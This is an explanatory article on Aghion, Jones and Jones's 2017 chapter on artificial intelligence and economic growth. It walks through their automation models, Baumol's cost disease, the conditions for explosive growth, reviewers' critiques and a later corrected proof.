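# Aghion, Jones and Jones on artificial intelligence and economic growth

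## What is the paper, and what puzzle does it start from?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin F. Jones and Charles I. Jones ask how a country's growth and the division of its income change as machines take over more and more of the work that people do. They treat artificial intelligence as the latest stage of automation, a process at least two centuries old that runs from the spinning jenny through steam and electricity to computer chips. They define automation as switching a task from labour to capital, meaning machines, software and computers. A task is one of the many steps needed to produce goods or ideas. They apply this definition first to the production of goods and then to research, and work out when growth stays steady, when it speeds up and when, in theory, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

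Aghion, Jones and Jones choose to treat AI as the next phase of automation rather than a sharp break, though they hedge this with "perhaps". This lets them draw on two hundred years of evidence. Any model of automation then has to fit what automation has already done to growth and incomes, and the simplest model does not.

### From a conference in Toronto to a book chapter

When they wrote the paper, Benjamin Jones taught at Northwestern University, Charles Jones at Stanford, and Aghion at the Collège de France and the London School of Economics. Aghion later shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics with Joel Mokyr and Peter Howitt for explaining growth driven by innovation (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2025, *Press release*).

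The paper began as a talk at the first conference on the economics of AI held by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, in Toronto in September 2017. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb organised the conference and wanted it and the resulting book to set a research agenda, as they explained in the *Introduction to "The Economics of Artificial Intelligence"*. The programme, NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), lists Aghion, Jones and Jones as speakers on the second morning, 14 September, with Patrick Francois of the University of British Columbia as discussant. They released the working paper in October, and it became a chapter of the conference book, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda*, in 2019.

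That origin helps explain why the paper covers many models, while a typical economics paper goes very deep into one. Benjamin Jones said in a later talk, GovAI's *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, that the three wanted to look across the growth models economists already had and ask how one would put AI into each.

The printed version of the chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones contains errors, so the corrected copy on Charles Jones's Stanford website is better for following the algebra. That copy already had corrections for five errors when the economist Philip Trammell reviewed it for The Unjournal's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a set of signed public reviews from 2023. Trammell found five more and judged that none of the ten overturned the central conclusions.

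One part of the chapter is about firms rather than growth models. Aghion and colleagues conjecture that AI will make rivals' products easier to imitate, which would encourage innovation where competition is weak but discourage it where copying is too fast. They also conjecture that firms will become flatter, with fewer middle layers, and that low-skilled workers who keep their jobs in AI-intensive firms will earn an unusually large premium for working there. The other reviewer, Seth Benzell (2023), in *Evaluation 1 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, called this part "a bit of a disappointment" because it is less organised than the rest and has no model behind it. He thought it just as plausible that AI would increase centralisation.

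### Four concepts

A production function is an equation that gives an economy's output for each combination of inputs. The usual letters are Y for output, K for capital, L for labour and A for the level of technology, meaning everything that lets the same workers and machines produce more.

Capital grows when people invest more than is needed to replace what wears out. Suppose an economy has output of 100 and capital of 300, which is about the American ratio that Charles Jones (2015) gives in *The Facts of Economic Growth*. If it invests 20 and loses 5 percent of its capital, or 15, to wear, its capital grows by 5. More output pays for more machines, which produce more output, but it doesn't produce more workers in the same way.

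The capital share is the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of capital. The labour share is the rest, which goes to workers.

The fourth concept, the elasticity of substitution, matters most for the argument. It is written ε and measures how easily one task can replace another. If one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, ε is the percentage by which buyers increase their use of it relative to the other. For example, a household has to wash its clothes and then dry them on a line. If the washing machine runs ten times as fast but the line stays the same length, the household gets more wet shirts but no more dry ones. Washing can't replace drying at all, so ε is zero. Most pairs of tasks allow some substitution, so their ε is higher.

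When ε = 1, a case economists call Cobb-Douglas production, the extra quantity exactly offsets the lower price, so each task keeps a fixed share of spending. A task that gets cheaper gains share if ε is above one and loses share if ε is below one. With ε = 0.5, for instance, halving the relative price of a task raises its relative use by a factor of only about 1.41, so relative spending on it drops to 71 percent of what it was. An elasticity below one also makes every task essential, in the sense that if the amount of one task is fixed, output cannot rise past a certain level no matter how much the others increase.

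### Zeira's model

Aghion, Jones and Jones start from a model by Joseph Zeira. In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), Zeira studied inventions that save labour but need more capital. He was interested in differences between countries, and found that only countries with high productivity adopt such inventions and that adoption widens their lead.

Aghion and colleagues use a stripped-down version. Output comes from n tasks multiplied together,

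Y = A · X₁^α₁ · X₂^α₂ · … · Xₙ^αₙ,

where the exponents measure the importance of each task and add up to one. This is the Cobb-Douglas case, ε = 1. If firms have not automated a task, one unit of labour produces one unit of it. Once they have, one unit of capital does.

Suppose there are twelve equally important tasks, each with exponent 1/12, and machines do four of them. Capital spreads over the four, K/4 to each, and labour over the remaining eight, L/8 to each. Multiplying everything out gives a constant times A·K^(1/3)·L^(2/3). In general,

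Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α),

with α now standing for the share of tasks that firms have automated. When markets pay capital what an extra unit of it adds to output, α is also the capital share. Machines that do a third of the tasks bring in a third of the income.

The growth rate takes one more step. Let technology A grow at rate g. Output per worker then grows at g plus α times the growth of capital per worker. With a constant investment rate, capital per worker ends up growing exactly as fast as output per worker: if it lagged, investment would be large relative to the stock and would push it up, and if it ran ahead, wear would eat the excess. Call the common growth rate g_y. Then g_y = g + α·g_y, and so

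g_y = g / (1 − α).

With g at 1 percent and α at 1/3, income per worker grows by 1.5 percent a year. With α at 1/2, it grows by 2 percent. Better technology raises output by 1 percent directly. Some of that extra output becomes new capital, which raises output by a further α percent, and so on. The rounds add up to 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1.5 in the first case and 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 in the second. Over a century, income grows to 4.4 times its starting level at 1.5 percent a year and 7.2 times at 2 percent.

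### The puzzle

In Zeira's model, more automation permanently raises the capital share and the growth rate. Automation has continued since the Industrial Revolution, so both should have risen throughout that time.

In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed a few regularities that a theory of growth should reproduce. As Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019) put them in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, output per worker and capital per worker grow at rates with no trend, and the return on capital, the capital-output ratio and the capital share have no trend either.

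The American record fits this pattern well. Jones calculates that income per person grew by about 2 percent a year for nearly 150 years, from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014 (in 2009 dollars). Growth averaged 2.06 percent between 1900 and 1950 and 2.16 percent between 1950 and 2007, while factories, farms and offices automated a great many tasks. The capital share averaged 34.2 percent between 1948 and 2000.

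Kaldor's facts are approximate, and they have held less well in recent decades. The capital share reached 38.7 percent by 2012 in the same data. *Growth and the Kaldor Facts* confirms the overall picture for the years since the war, but also documents a slowdown in growth since the 1970s in both the United States and the United Kingdom, and a fall in the American labour share since 1990. These changes still don't fit Zeira's model, which ties growth and the capital share together, because in the recent American data growth fell while the capital share rose. A fall in g could account for the slowdown, but the cause of that fall would lie outside the model.

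### Two ways out

In *The Race Between Machine and Man*, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2016) offered one answer, that people keep getting new tasks. In their model, research can either automate an existing task or invent a new, more complex one that people do better than machines. For example, an economy might use tasks 1 to 100, with machines doing the first 30. Research then adds ten tasks at the top, which replace the ten oldest, and automates ten more. The economy now uses tasks 11 to 110 and machines do 11 to 40, which is still 30 out of 100. Automation never stops, but α, the growth rate and the capital share stay the same.

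This requires the two kinds of research to advance at the same pace, which would be a strange coincidence unless something kept them in balance. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, a burst of automation makes it cheaper to produce with labour, which weakens the incentive to automate the next task and strengthens the incentive to invent tasks for people. But if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, nobody has enough reason to create new tasks, and the economy becomes fully automated. Acemoglu and Restrepo compare that outcome to the fate of horses, an analogy they take from the economist Wassily Leontief. They argue that horses were displaced because, unlike people, they had no advantage in new and more complex tasks.

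There is some evidence that new work appears. Railways and cranes displaced coachmen and dockers, but also created jobs for machinists, conductors and back-office clerks. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 330 American occupations and found that those with 10 percentage points more new job titles at the start of a decade grew about 5 percent faster over the next ten years. Extra growth in occupations with new titles accounts for about half of the rise in American employment between 1980 and 2007. This is decent evidence that new tasks matter, but it doesn't measure whether they arrive as fast as machines take over old ones, as a constant α requires.

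Aghion and colleagues regard new tasks as one possible solution to the puzzle and base their own on an older observation. In 1967 the economist William Baumol pointed out that sectors with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow growth take a growing share of spending. Farming's share shrank, and manufacturing's later did too in many countries, while the share of many services grew. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease.

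The mechanism depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε. Imagine an economy that spends half its income on food and half on nursing, with ε = 0.5. Farm productivity rises by 4 percent a year and nursing never improves. Once farm productivity has doubled, food costs half as much relative to nursing, and its share of spending falls to 41 percent. The share is 33 percent after a second doubling and about 3 percent after ten, which take about 177 years. Overall productivity growth is the average of the two sectors' growth rates weighted by their shares of spending, so it falls from 2 percent a year to near 0.1 percent, even though farm productivity still rises by 4 percent a year. Nursing holds the economy back because it is, in the authors' words, "essential and yet hard to improve".

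Baumol's observation alone doesn't fit Kaldor's facts either, because it leads to slowing growth, while Zeira's model leads to accelerating growth. But the two effects work against each other, since automation keeps adding tasks to the fast-improving part of the economy while the cost disease keeps shrinking the share of income that each of those tasks earns. Aghion and colleagues therefore use Zeira's division of tasks between people and machines and set ε below one, so they no longer need α to stay constant.

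## How can nearly all tasks be automated while growth stays steady?

Zeira's model multiplies the tasks together. Aghion and colleagues keep the rest of it but make output depend on an average over a very large number of equally important tasks,

Y = A · [average of X^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where X is the amount of each task. The parameter ρ sets the elasticity of substitution through ε = 1/(1−ρ), so a negative ρ means that ε is below one. The examples below all use ρ = −1, which gives ε = 0.5.

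Let β be the share of tasks that machines do, and count all the tasks together as one. Capital spreads evenly over the automated tasks, K/β to each, and labour over the rest, L/(1−β) to each. Output is then

Y = A · [β·(K/β)^ρ + (1−β)·(L/(1−β))^ρ]^(1/ρ),

and collecting the β terms gives

Y = A · [β^(1−ρ)·K^ρ + (1−β)^(1−ρ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

This looks forbidding, but with A = 1 and ρ = −1 it shrinks to

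Y = 1 / [β²/K + (1−β)²/L].

In an economy with 100 workers and 300 units of capital, where machines do half the tasks, the capital and labor terms in the brackets are 0.25/300 and 0.25/100, and output is 300. The capital term is a quarter of the sum, which is also capital's share of income.

### A race between two forces

The ratio of the capital share to the labour share is (β/(1−β))^(1−ρ) · (K/L)^ρ. This ratio rises with β and falls with capital per worker, because ρ is negative.

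In the example, raising β from 50 to 60 percent lifts the capital share from 25 to 43 percent. Doubling the capital stock while β stays at 50 percent cuts the capital share to 14 percent, because automated tasks become cheaper and make up a smaller share of spending, as food did relative to nursing. If both happen together, the capital share is 27 percent, close to the original 25.

Automation raises output only if each automated task has more capital than each remaining task has labour. Otherwise, it would shift tasks to the scarcer input. In the example, each automated task has 600 units of capital and each remaining task has 200 units of labour, so the condition is met.

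Which force is stronger depends on how fast firms automate as capital accumulates, and Aghion and colleagues concede that economists don't know enough to model that properly. They instead assume paths for β and work out the consequences. Benzell thought this was the right level of detail for a paper on such general questions.

### Why automation works like better labour

In this model, automation has the same effect as making workers more productive and removing some capital, although one might expect it to act like an improvement in machines.

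The limit that each input puts on output shows why. With half the tasks automated, 300 units of capital allow at most 300/β², or 1,200 units of output, however many workers there are. The 100 workers allow at most 100/(1−β)², or 400, however much capital there is. When β rises to 60 percent, capital's limit falls to 833 and labour's rises to 625. Machines can now do more kinds of work, but the same capital has to cover more tasks that the economy can't do without, and when ε is below one the second effect is larger. Labour's limit rises because the same workers have fewer tasks to cover. If ε were above one, these effects would reverse.

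This matters because of a 1961 theorem by the economist Hirofumi Uzawa. Under the theorem, steady growth with constant income shares requires technical progress that works as if it multiplied the number of workers, unless ε is exactly one. Trammell (2023) points out in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'* that this is absurd if taken literally, because it means people work ever faster beside machines that never change. Automation gives the theorem a more believable interpretation, in which workers become more productive because machines take over their other tasks.

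### Steady growth with almost everything automated

Suppose A stays constant and firms automate 1 percent of the remaining tasks every year. Starting from zero, β reaches 63 percent after a century, 90 percent after about 230 years and 99 percent after about 460, but it never reaches 100 percent.

The share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 percent a year, so labour's ceiling, L/(1−β)², rises by about 2 percent a year even though the number of workers doesn't change. Half of that rise comes from having 1 percent more workers on each remaining task, and half from having 1 percent fewer tasks in which people hold output back. As β approaches one, spreading capital over more tasks lowers its ceiling, K/β², by less and less, and the ceiling approaches K.

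From then on the economy behaves like a textbook one whose workforce grows by 2 percent a year, and output and capital grow at that rate too. Let the investment rate be 21 percent of output and depreciation 5 percent of capital. Investment has to replace the 5 percent that wears out and add another 2 percent, so capital settles at 0.21/(0.05 + 0.02) = 3 times output. The capital share is β²·Y/K, which approaches 1/3. In general it approaches (s/(g+δ))^ρ, where s is the investment rate, g the growth rate and δ depreciation, as Aghion and colleagues write it in their slides about the chapter. (The chapter's version lacks the inner brackets.)

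Workers therefore keep about two thirds of national income while doing almost none of the tasks. At 99 percent automation, the average task done by people earns roughly 200 times as much as the average task done by machines, because automated tasks have become cheap while the remaining human work is still essential.

Trammell wrote that the model "deserves a place in all but the most elementary introductions to growth theory". He thought low substitutability between tasks made it unsurprising that some model could have this outcome, but he was surprised that arguably the most reasonable simple account of past automation did. He took that as a powerful argument that AI will continue the pattern of automation with steady growth for the foreseeable future.

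Growth stays steady only if automation is slow enough. Aghion and colleagues credit Pascual Restrepo with working out that the capital share goes to one if automation is too fast relative to the investment rate. In the example, the threshold is 8 percent of remaining tasks a year. At 4 percent, output would grow by 8 percent a year and the capital share would settle at 62 percent. Above 8 percent, the ceiling that labour sets on output rises by more than 16 percent a year, which is faster than capital can grow. Even if capital earned all the income and each unit of it produced one unit of output, it would grow by only 16 percent a year, because investment would add 21 percent and wear would remove 5 percent. Machines therefore become the bottleneck, and the labour share falls to zero.

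### The fixed investment rate

Both the 1/3 and the 8 percent depend on the investment rate, which Aghion and colleagues hold constant. Benzell considered this their main omission. In his models with several generations, young people save out of their wages for retirement, and old people spend. Automation moves income from wages to capital, and so from savers to spenders. Investment then falls, sometimes far enough to leave later generations poorer than they would have been without automation.

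In the worked example, if the investment rate dropped from 21 to 14 percent, long-run growth would still be 2 percent, but capital would settle at twice output instead of three times, and output would end up a quarter lower than it would otherwise have been. The capital share would rise to a half, and the threshold for automation would drop from 8 to 4.5 percent a year.

Saving might not fall, though. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, cite evidence that people who live mostly on wages currently save less than people who live mostly on capital. If so, automation would raise saving. They also find that, under standard assumptions about people's willingness to wait, saving can't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating once machines can fully replace labour and keep improving at a constant rate. Benzell's objection is therefore strongest in the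 case this section considers, where people are still essential.

### What happens when machines also get better

Aghion and colleagues admit that the model has a more basic limit. Steady growth requires automation to be the only form of technical progress, which they say "seems too extreme". Machines also keep improving after they take over a task, as when farmers replaced the plough with the tractor and then got combine harvesters and satellite guidance.

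If A also grows, capital grows faster than labour's ceiling and the capital share falls. In the worked example, if A rises by 1 percent a year, long-run growth goes up to 3 percent and the capital share eventually halves about every 70 years.

In a second simulation in the chapter, A grows by 2 percent a year and automation proceeds at exactly the pace that keeps the capital share constant for 150 years. With ρ = −1, this requires β to grow at (1−β)/2 times the growth rate of capital per worker. For example, if β is 50 percent and capital per worker grows by 3 percent in a year, β has to grow by 0.75 percent, to just under 50.4 percent. Aghion and colleagues call this a knife-edge condition.

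The model now matches the historical behavior of the capital share, but not of growth. When the capital share is constant, output growth equals the growth of A plus β times the growth of capital. If A grows by 2 percent and capital by 3 percent, output growth rises from 3.5 to 3.8 percent as automation raises β from 50 to 60 percent. Faster output growth then allows capital to grow faster, so the economy keeps accelerating until automation stops. Zeira's model has the same problem, although there β is also the capital share.

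In a third simulation, automation runs for 30 years, stops for 30 and starts again, while A grows by 0.4 percent a year throughout. The capital share and growth tend to rise while automation is running, and better machines pull the capital share down during the pauses. In year 100 the capital share is fairly high and growth fairly low, roughly as in the United States in recent years. But Aghion and colleagues say that changing the parameters can produce a wide range of outcomes, including a different path for the capital share after year 100, so the resemblance is weak evidence for the model.

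Trammell disliked this simulation, calling it an "awkward model-tweak". If automation fluctuates, it is no surprise that growth and income shares do too. He also thought it lost one of the simple model's strengths, its ability to explain why capital relative to output and the capital share have both risen over the long run. In an ordinary production function, those two increases together imply that ε is above one. Thomas Piketty accepts that conclusion, but Trammell sees extensive evidence against it, and Trammell and Korinek likewise put today's elasticity between capital and labour at one or less. Rising automation can explain both increases with ε below one. With ρ = −1, ε is only 0.5, but if capital goes from 3 to 3.5 times output while β goes from 70 to 80 percent, the capital share rises from 16 to 18 percent.

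The chapter also sketches a case with both automation and better machines, in which A improves only capital. Better machines lower the capital share while automation raises it, and growth is steady if the two effects offset each other exactly. In the example, going from 50 to 60 percent automation spreads capital thinner by a factor of 1.44, so machines would have to become 44 percent more productive over the same period. This can't continue forever if all machines improve equally, because going from 50 to 100 percent automation offsets only a fourfold improvement. For the balance to last while machines keep improving, newly automated tasks have to start out with ever less productive machines, which rising wages can make worth buying.

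Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu turned the idea into a full theory in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2024). Capital advances by taking over more tasks and by becoming more productive, and together these can produce steady growth in line with Uzawa's theorem, as long as they stay in balance. The theory therefore doesn't need to assume that machines never get better, which was the least believable part of the original result.

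### The evidence on capital shares

In the chapter's data on American industries, capital shares have risen in many sectors, including farming, construction, chemicals, motor vehicles, telecommunications and retail. The main exceptions are education, government and health. Their capital shares have held steady or risen slightly since 1990, after a large fall between 1950 and 1980 that Aghion and colleagues can't explain.

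Carmakers bought more than 56 percent of new industrial robots in 2014, so their industry should be the best place to look for an effect of automation. Computers and electronics came next with under 12 percent. In the manufacture of transport equipment, the capital share rose strongly over recent decades in the United States, France, Germany and Spain, but it has fallen in Italy and Britain since 1995. By 2014 it was above 50 percent in the United States and around 20 percent in Britain. Part of that gap may arise because the American figures cover only motor vehicles, while the European ones also include aircraft and ships.

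Aghion and colleagues plotted the change in each American industry's capital share between 2004 and 2014 against the change in its stock of robots, and found little correlation. They cite a more formal study by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, covering 1993 to 2007. It also found no systematic link between robots and income shares, but it found an association between robots and higher labour productivity.

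Trammell counts this pattern as evidence for the model, since automation raised productivity without raising the capital share. That seems a bit generous, because two opposing forces could make the capital share rise, fall or stay the same, and industrial robots are a small part of automation. Aghion and colleagues are more cautious and say that changes in market power, unions and the mix of firms could easily hide any effect in such a simple comparison.

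Benzell objected to what the data measure. Capital income in such figures usually means everything that doesn't go to workers, so it includes profits that firms earn through market power. The chapter suggests that the capital share may have risen because dominant firms grew and mark-ups over cost increased. Benzell reads the same research as showing that the profit share rose instead, and he thinks the share of physical capital probably fell. If he is right, Trammell's argument from the rising capital share loses much of its support, at least for recent decades. The model still allows a falling share, though, when capital accumulates faster than firms automate.

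Aghion, Jones and Jones (2023) accepted the reviewers' criticisms in *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations of "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, writing on The Unjournal's page that "we agree with them all".

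## When would automation make growth explode?

So far technology, A, has either stayed constant or grown at a rate that Aghion and colleagues simply assumed. In reality it comes from research, and machines can take over research tasks too. Aghion and colleagues mention some from their own work, such as typing up papers, analysing data and solving equations. To model this they use an idea production function, an equation for how much new knowledge research produces:

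new ideas per year = A^φ · (research effort).

Research effort is an average over many research tasks, built in the same way as output in the previous section. From here on, β is the share of research tasks that machines do. The parameter φ measures how existing knowledge affects the making of new ideas. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology,

g_A = (research effort) / A^(1−φ).

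If φ is one, constant research effort produces constant growth. If φ is lower, the same effort produces less and less growth as A rises, which economists describe as ideas getting harder to find. Once A has doubled, keeping growth at its old rate takes twice the research effort if φ = 0, four times if φ = −1 and eight times if φ = −2.

### Automating part of research

Suppose that the share of research tasks done by machines, β, rises once, from 50 to 60 percent. Let ε be 0.5 and let capital be plentiful, so that people are the bottleneck. With S researchers, the ceiling on research effort is S/(1−β)², which rises by 56 percent. Technology grows 56 percent faster at first, but it also reaches the harder ideas sooner, so the extra growth fades. With φ = −1, the level of technology, A, ends up 25 percent higher than it would have been without the change, and its long-run growth rate is the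 same as before.

This result needs both ε and φ to be below one. If φ is one, the same step raises growth permanently. It also does so if ε is one because, as in Zeira's model, capital can accumulate and now counts for more. If ε is above one, research can proceed without people, and growth explodes under fairly general conditions even if firms never automate another task. Aghion and colleagues focus on ε below one for this reason.

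Things are different if automation continues. Let machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year. As in goods production, concentrating the same people on fewer tasks works like hiring more of them. In the long run,

g_A = (g_C + g_S) / (1 − φ),

where g_C is the gain from this concentration and g_S is the growth in the number of researchers. With ε = 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year makes g_C 2 percent. If the number of researchers is constant and φ is −1, technology grows by 1 percent a year. Without automation, the number of researchers would have to double every 35 years to achieve that.

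The economist Clancy, in *What if we could automate invention?*, has a simpler version in which no task can replace another. Each step up in technology takes twice as much work as the last, and the number of inventors grows by 0.7 percent a year, so each step takes a century. If machines also take over 2.3 percent of the remaining tasks every year, the labour available for each remaining task grows by 3 percent a year and doubles in 23 years, so each step takes 23 years. After a century, machines do 90 percent of the tasks, but each step still takes 23 years. The speed of progress depends on how fast people automate research, and the share already automated makes no difference until it reaches 100 percent.

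Trammell thought this part of the chapter was incomplete because it assumes a pace of automation, when automation is presumably itself a product of research. Jones and Tonetti have since modelled the link between research and automation and found that growth accelerates, but slowly.

### Two kinds of explosion

Now suppose that invention in Clancy's example is fully automated. Each step up in technology lets the economy build ten times as many robot inventors, while the next step takes only twice as much work, so each step takes a fifth as long as the one before. If the first step takes a century, the next takes 20 years, then 4, then less than one. Infinitely many steps would then fit into 100 + 20 + 4 + 0.8 + … = 125 years.

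Aghion and colleagues call this a Type II growth explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date, a singularity in the mathematical sense. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. For example, it might double every 35 years, from 2 to 4 to 8 percent and so on. People who predict a "technological singularity" may mean either type. Aghion and colleagues interpret the writer Vernor Vinge as predicting Type II, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a singularity around 2045, seems to them to mean Type I.

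Infinite output is physically impossible. Trammell and Korinek think the relevant possibility is that growth resembles one of these paths for a while, until land or energy runs short. Trammell adds that steady exponential growth can't last forever either, so this impossibility is not an objection specific to explosive growth.

### Machines make all the goods

In the chapter's first example, machines do every task in goods production, and output is Y = A·K. Here A is output per unit of capital, or roughly how many machines a machine can make in a year. If technology grows at rate g, output grows at

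g + sA − δ,

where s is again the investment rate and δ depreciation.

If g is 1 percent, s stays at 21 percent and δ at 5 percent, and each unit of capital initially produces a third of a unit of output a year, growth starts at 1 + 7 − 5 = 3 percent. After 70 years A has doubled, and growth is 1 + 14 − 5 = 10 percent. After another 70 years it is 24 percent. This is a Type I explosion because growth keeps rising but never becomes infinite.

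Growth can explode without steady technological progress. Trammell points out that if a constant number of people do all the research and ideas get harder to find, A grows ever more slowly in percentage terms, but both A and the growth rate of output still rise without limit.

### Machines do all the research

Next, Aghion and colleagues assume that machines do all the research and people make the goods, so that new ideas per year are K·A^φ, where K is capital and A is technology. Better technology raises output, which adds to the capital stock, and more capital does more research. A simplified version replaces K with A, since capital accumulates out of output and output depends on A. The growth rate of technology is then A^φ.

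Growth is constant if φ is zero and slows down if φ is negative. If φ is positive, growth rises with the level of technology, A, which becomes infinite after 1/(φ·g₀) years, where g₀ is the initial growth rate. With initial growth of 2 percent and φ = 0.5, this takes 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100 years. Growth takes 50 years to double to 4 percent, then reaches 20 percent by year 90 and 200 percent by year 99, when technology is 10,000 times its starting level.

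In the full version of the model, capital grows more slowly than technology, so the explosion comes later than the simplified equation implies. Aghion and colleagues show that growth still explodes at a finite date whenever φ is positive.

### Machines do part of both

The third example has a Type II explosion while people still do some of the work. Both production functions are Cobb-Douglas, with ε = 1:

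Y = A^σ · K^α · L^(1−α),

new ideas per year = K^β · A^φ · (a constant for the researchers).

Machines do a share α of the goods tasks and a share β of the research tasks, and σ measures how strongly ideas raise goods output. The numbers of workers and researchers don't change. Output becomes infinite in finite time if

γ = [σ/(1−α)] · [β/(1−φ)]

is greater than one. If technology is 1 percent better, capital eventually rises by σ/(1−α) percent, because extra output pays for extra capital, which produces more output. If capital is 1 percent larger, technology eventually rises by β/(1−φ) percent. So γ is the size of a 1 percent improvement after one trip around the loop.

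Suppose σ = 1 and φ = −1. If half of all tasks are automated in both goods and research, the two terms are 2 and 0.25, so γ is 0.5. Each round is half as large as the last, and the process dies out. If 80 percent are automated, the terms are 5 and 0.4, so γ is 2 and each round is twice as large as the last. Growth is steady in the long run if γ is exactly one.

The share of tasks that machines must exceed depends on φ, as the table shows for σ = 1 and α = β.

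| φ | Research effort needed for the same growth after A doubles | Share of goods and research tasks above which output explodes | Does automating all research, but no goods tasks, cause an explosion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1/3 | Yes |
| 0 | 2 times | 1/2 | No |
| −1 | 4 times | 2/3 | No |
| −2 | 8 times | 3/4 | No |

These shares hold only if ε is exactly one, which Trammell and Korinek call an edge case, so they should not be read as forecasts. If ε is below one, which Aghion and colleagues think is more natural, people remain a bottleneck even at 99 percent automation, and growth does not explode until machines can do everything.

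### The faulty proof and its replacements

The condition on γ is correct, but the published proof is not. Aghion and colleagues multiplied the growth rates of capital and technology together and tried to show that technology must grow at least as fast as A^((γ−1)/2), which would be enough for a singularity. Their last step combines several powers of A into one with the exponent γ − 1. This doesn't follow, because combining powers means adding and subtracting their exponents, while γ comes from multiplying and dividing parameters.

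In *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, Charles Jones (2026) recounts that Trammell pointed out the error and supplied a correct proof. Jones was happy that the proof wasn't trivial but suspected there was a cleaner one, and he used the problem to test AI models. On 13 December 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro gave him a proof that he calls elegant and wishes he had come up with himself in 2017.

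The difficulty is that capital and technology each appear in their own growth equation as well as in the other's. ChatGPT's proof gets rid of this by tracking k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ) instead. Leaving out constants and depreciation, the equations become

change in k = a^(σ/(1−φ)),

change in a = k^(β/(1−α)).

Now k and a depend only on each other. The two exponents measure how strongly each responds to the other, and their product is γ.

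If the exponents are n and m, dividing one equation by the other shows that k^(m+1) eventually grows in proportion to a^(n+1). Eliminating k leaves a single equation in which a increases each year by an amount proportional to a^η, with η = m(n+1)/(m+1). This is the same kind of equation as in the case of fully automated research, so a reaches infinity in finite time if η is above one. That happens exactly when γ, which equals m·n, is above one. With σ = 1 and the other three parameters at 1/2, for example, n is 2, m is 1, γ is 2 and η is 1.5.

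Depreciation doesn't change the answer. It subtracts an amount proportional to k, and the feedback eventually outgrows that.

### A superintelligence that improves itself

In many futurists' accounts, an AI first makes itself vastly more intelligent, and then the economy explodes. The chapter's fourth example divides tasks into cognitive and physical ones. The AI raises its own productivity at cognitive tasks according to the same equation as before, so its intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date if the exponent is positive.

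Output need not explode when intelligence does. Aghion and colleagues think it uncontroversial that physical tasks are essential, in which case unlimited thinking may have only a modest direct effect on the production of goods. For output to explode too, the AI has to speed up progress in physical tasks. They write down an equation in which productivity at physical tasks improves faster the more intelligent the AI is. But they also say that one could instead put a fixed ceiling on physical productivity, and then output wouldn't explode. The example is mainly useful for locating the disagreement, because the equation assumes an answer to the important question of how much intelligence helps with physical work.

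### If ideas get harder to find

In two of these examples, fully automated research and the self-improving AI, growth explodes only if an exponent is positive. Aghion and colleagues object that research on growth points to low values of φ.

They distinguish two possible causes. One is the burden of knowledge, which means researchers have to learn more and more before they can contribute anything new. An AI might escape that burden if it can absorb far more than a person can. The other is that people find the easy ideas first, like fishermen emptying a pond. AI may produce better fishermen, they write, but "it would not change what is in the pond".

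Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that corresponds to a φ of about −2, if twice the research effort produces twice the ideas. At that value, fully automating research while people still make the goods wouldn't sustain even exponential growth if the population stayed constant. If the population grew by 1 percent a year, automating research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology only from a third of a percent to half a percent.

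Growth could still surge temporarily. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has doubled about every ten months.

The estimate for the whole economy may also be a poor guide to automated research. Average ability may have declined as more people became researchers, a problem that copying the best AI model would avoid. Allowing for this decline raises φ to about −0.7. In semiconductors, efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the research workforce, which implies a φ of about 0.8 if chip researchers got no help from advances elsewhere. That is a strong assumption, but the result shows how much the prospect of explosive growth depends on which kind of research is automated.

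Trammell's more fundamental reply is that φ stops mattering if machines do everything. As α approaches one, σ/(1−α) grows without limit, so γ eventually exceeds one however low φ is. Even with φ = −10 and σ = 1, γ exceeds one if machines do all research and more than 91 percent of goods tasks. When machines can build more machines without people, capital grows exponentially even with no new ideas. If those machines also do research, research effort grows enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and better technology then makes capital grow faster still.

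Full automation of both goods and research therefore always leads to a Type II explosion in this model. Trammell wrote that this "could have been the paper's headline result", but the chapter never states it outright. He thought Aghion and colleagues generally played down the most radical possibilities, perhaps because they expected other economists to react badly. He noted that their discussant, Patrick Francois, readily accepted that general AI might come soon.

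A modest role for natural resources wouldn't prevent the explosion. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5 percent. If it stayed there, α could still reach 0.95, and with φ = −2 and σ = 1, machines would need to do only a little over 15 percent of research tasks. If resources became a tighter constraint, growth could eventually slow, but only after accelerating for a substantial period.

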